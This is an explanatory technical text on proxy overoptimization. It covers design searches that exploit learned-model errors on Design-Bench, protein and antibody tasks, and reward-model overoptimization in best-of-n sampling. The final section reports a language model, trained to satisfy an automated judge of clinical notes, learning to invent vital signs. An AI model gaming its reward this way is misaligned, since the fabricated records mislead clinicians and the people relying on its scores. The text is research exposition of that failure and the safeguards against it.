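Suppose a design has one feature x and its true score is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 when x = 5. The engineer has measured designs only from x = 0 to x = 4, and the network fits them perfectly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so assume that beyond the data the prediction continues in a straight line with the slope it had at x = 4, which is 2. With η = 0.5, each step then moves x by 1:

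| Steps | x | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 5 | 26 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 28 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 36 | 0 |

The first step raises the true score. After that, the true score falls while the predicted score keeps rising at the same rate, so the predictions can't be used to decide where to stop.

When a design has many features, a search can also change it mostly in ways that don't improve it. Suppose the network has correctly learned a slope of 1 for one feature, but has also learned a false slope of 0.1, up or down, for each of 5,000 other features that have no effect. The false slopes together have a length of 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7, so each step moves the design about seven times as far in useless directions as in the useful one.

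That drift is usually harmful, because good designs are rare. When Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) drew designs at random in *Design-Bench*, a set of test problems for these methods, the designs generally scored below the best ones in the data. But a search has to leave the data to improve on it. For example, one measured robot may have the best legs and another the best body, and the improvement comes from combining them.

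### The Design-Bench tasks

Design-Bench has eight tasks, with between about 1,100 and 50,000 measured designs each. Every method proposes 128 designs, and the benchmark reports the best true score among them. Plain gradient ascent took 200 steps from each of the 128 best designs in the data. The table compares it with two guarded methods, explained below. The scores are averages over eight runs, on a scale normalized for each task:

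| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Lowest of five networks | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Drug molecule | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Image-recognition network | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Shape of a simulated "ant" robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
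| Shape of a simulated "D'Kitty" robot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 2.06 |

On the ant task, plain gradient ascent started from designs scoring up to 0.57 and ended with none above 0.29. It did very well on the shortest DNA sequences, where the data already contain about half of all possible designs, so the search can't move far from known ones.

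Reporting only the best of 128 designs is lenient, because a method can score well even if the other 127 are useless. This measure suits a laboratory that can test all of them.

### Conservative objective models

The last column comes from a method that Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, had introduced a year earlier. It changes the training of the network so that predictions are low where a search is likely to end up. The training loss is

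½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α(E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)])

The first term is the usual squared error over the measured designs D. For the second, the program starts from measured designs and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network, and μ is the collection of designs where those searches end. Training lowers the predictions at these endpoints. It also raises them at the measured designs, which keeps the network from predicting low scores everywhere. In the one-feature example, training would lower the prediction of 36 at x = 10.

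To see how strong the push is, hold the endpoints fixed and suppose that the network can fit any function. Setting the slope of the loss to zero at each design gives

f̂(x) = average measured score at x − α[μ(x)/D(x) − 1]

where μ(x) and D(x) are the shares of endpoints and of data at x. With α = 0.5, a kind of design that makes up 1 per cent of the data but 5 per cent of the endpoints has its prediction lowered by 2. A kind where no search ends has its prediction raised by 0.5. Where there are no data at all, the formula would lower the prediction without limit. The 2021 method therefore adjusts α during training to hold the average gap between endpoints and data near a chosen value.

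Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough and some technical assumptions hold, the average prediction at the endpoints is no higher than the average true score there. The guarantee covers only the region the training searches reached, so the final search also takes 50 steps. In their tests, changing the number of steps affected the designs' true scores much less than it did with plain gradient ascent.

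The conservative model beat the best measured design on all eight Design-Bench tasks, but it wasn't always the best method. An unguarded evolutionary search, which mutates designs and keeps the best-scoring ones, averaged 1.21 on the ant, with a standard deviation of 0.73 between runs. On the image-recognition networks it scored 0.99, more than twice the conservative model's score.

### When the judge is also a model

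Plain gradient ascent beat the conservative model on superconductors, but nobody made the proposed materials. The benchmark scored them with a second model, a random forest fitted to more data than the methods received. If a method's model and the random forest share an error, a design that exploits it would count as a success.

*Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the ranking of design methods for biological sequences depends on the model that judges the designs. It compared 12 methods after retraining the judging model with five random seeds, so only the random choices made in training differed. On a task to design a fluorescent protein, three different methods came first across the five seeds. Changing the type of judging model had a larger effect, and moved one method from last place to second. Conservative models never ranked higher than fifth,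 and ranked eleventh under one of the judging models. Surana and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to judging models that predict poorly on sequences unlike their training data.

Later papers still use conservative models as a baseline. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) compares its method with them and with newer safeguards. One of these trains the network to rank designs instead of predicting their scores, and another uses a generative model to pull proposals back towards the data. Another family of methods, described in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), often learns the reverse prediction, from a desired score to a design. Small differences between such methods mean little on tasks where a learned model scores the designs. Better evidence comes from the robot tasks, which are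 scored by simulation, and the DNA tasks, for which laboratories have measured every possible sequence.

### Agreement and distance

Another safeguard is to train several networks on the same data and trust a high prediction only if they agree. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks, differing only in their random starting values, on versions of the small protein GB1 with one or two mutations. The networks' predictions agreed closely within two mutations of the natural protein but diverged for versions with more mutations, where some predictions were too extreme to be plausible.

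They then had eight models design proteins with 5 to 50 mutations and tested the designs in yeast. Most designs with 5 or 10 mutations worked, but success fell sharply beyond that. Single convolutional networks, the type used in the ensemble, produced few strong binders at 10 mutations. Designs optimized for the median prediction of the ensemble's 100 networks, or for the 5th percentile, did much better and matched those from a simpler type of network. The convolutional networks had been among the better models at predicting held-out proteins with four mutations, so choosing models by that test would have favored the wrong ones for design.

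Taking the lowest prediction in an ensemble is a small version of worst-case optimization. It works when the networks make different errors. In the one-feature example, the predictions of every network that fits the data well would probably keep rising past x = 4, so all of them would predict a high score for a bad design. In the ant results, using the lowest of five networks' predictions gave better designs than plain gradient ascent, but they still scored below the starting designs.

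Models of different kinds are less likely to share an error. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) describes a search for nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that spent 53 per cent of its effort on one protein framework because a structure-prediction model scored it highly. A second structure model rejected every resulting design. Using the second model to choose which frameworks to keep between rounds reduced the problem. Both models' scores are computer predictions, so the test doesn't establish which model was right.

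A search can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, maximize

ρμ(x) − σ(x)

where μ is now the predicted score and σ its standard deviation. They use a Gaussian process instead of a neural network, because its σ grows as designs become less like the data.

The researchers searched for antibodies that bind more strongly to a target, with and without the penalty, and made the top 48 from each search. Cells produced too little of the unpenalized designs to measure their binding. They successfully produced nearly all the penalized designs, five of which bound more strongly than anything in the training data.

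This is strong evidence for staying near the data, but the failure involved more than an overestimated score, because the model predicted binding and had no information on whether cells could make the protein. The penalty helped because proteins similar to known ones can usually be made. Molecule design carries the same risk, and *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns of molecules that score well but are unstable, toxic or hard to synthesize.

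### Exact search inside an integer program

Planners sometimes put a trained network inside a larger optimization problem, for example to choose the cheapest diet that people will still like. Most such networks consist of neurons that output h = max(0, g), where g is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, explain how to write each neuron as linear constraints with one yes-or-no variable z:

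g = h − k, 0 ≤ h ≤ Mz, 0 ≤ k ≤ M(1 − z)

Here k is an extra variable and M is a number that neither h nor k can exceed. If g = 3, z must be 1, so h = 3. If g = −2, z must be 0, so h = 0 and k = 2. With N neurons there are up to 2ᴺ combinations of z, but a solver can rule out most of them without checking each one.

Given enough time, the solver finds the highest prediction in the allowed region, whereas gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak nearby. A better optimizer can therefore lead to a worse design. Fang and Serra warn that the solution may lie outside the dataset. For their case study, they generated data from a known function so they could check the solution.

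Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, keep the solver near the data by requiring the solution to be a weighted average of observed points:

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

These constraints are linear, so the solver handles them easily. The region they allow is called the convex hull. In the one-feature example, it ends at x = 4, where the true score is 24. That is one point below the best design's score, but staying within the hull avoids the collapse at x = 10.

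The hull can still contain regions with no data. If some patients received 10 units of drug A and others received 10 units of drug B, a mixture of 5 and 5 is inside the hull even if no patient has received it. Maragno and colleagues therefore also group the data into clusters and keep the solution inside the hull of one cluster. They can also use an ensemble, for example by requiring several models to predict that a chemotherapy plan stays below a toxicity limit.

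The hull becomes too restrictive when there are many features. The hopping-robot task has 3,200 measured controllers with 5,126 features each, so their hull has no volume, and changing a single feature of a controller almost always moves it outside the hull. Maragno and colleagues let the user enlarge the hull, but the user must then decide how far to trust the model beyond the data.

### Picking a language model's answer

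Developers of language models use a similar search, called best-of-n sampling, when they generate n answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score from a reward model. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons in which people, or another model, chose the better of two answers.

Researchers measure how hard the selection pushes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for relative entropy, between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. Let u be an answer's percentile by reward score, from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over u, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n for them,

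KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can level off while the formula's value keeps growing. For a model with only four equally likely answers, for example, the divergence can't exceed log 4, or about 1.4.

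Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2023, measured what happens to quality as this pressure rises. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for the truth and labeled the data for training smaller ones. With d = √KL, the true reward for best-of-n followed

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at n of about 1,400, and at 60,000 the true reward is 7 per cent lower.

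Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. When Gao and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, penalizing the divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the reward at a given divergence.

The decline implies that some answers have errors that don't behave like independent, normally distributed noise, and that these errors dominate among the highest-scoring answers. If the score were the true reward plus such noise, the expected true reward would follow Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula and always rise with the score. The chosen answer would still tend to fall short of its score, but more selection would not make it worse on average.

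*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data, which the earlier work had not reduced to a formula. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

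√min(log M, KL)

where M is the number of comparisons. Selecting harder than log M therefore brings no further gain and risks exploiting errors. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192, the peak true reward closely followed √(log M). A plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40 per cent.

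### Guards that need new measurements

Conservative training, ensembles, uncertainty penalties, convex hulls and limits on KL divergence all work from existing data. But each has a setting that controls how far the search may go. Held-out data help little in choosing that setting because they come from the same region as the training data. New measurements can show whether the setting was right.

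The most direct approach is to make the proposed designs, measure them and retrain the network on the results. In the one-feature example, measuring x = 6 would give 24 instead of the predicted 28, and the retrained network's predictions would rise less steeply there.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study how to check a model with few measurements. Suppose the model badly overestimates one design in a thousand. A random sample of 100 designs has a 90 per cent chance of including none of these, but a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and its inflated score may make it the winner. They propose repeating the selection on fresh pools of candidates and measuring only the winners. If 59 winners in a row perform well, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate among winners is below 5 per cent.

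They tested a related audit on three tasks where every true score was known. With 120 rounds, the audit's results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the search's true performance. The correlation for R², a standard accuracy score, fell as low as 0.33. An audit applies only to one trained model and one source of candidates, so the engineer has to repeat it after retraining.

New labels can also repair a reward model. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a language model trained to score well with an automated judge of clinical notes learned to invent vital signs. After the researchers recalibrated the judge with new labels from a trusted source, 1.0 per cent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.6 per cent before any training. Quality rose only slightly, from 0.651 to 0.658. The choice of notes to label mattered, because labeling notes sampled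 from the model during training did not solve the problem.
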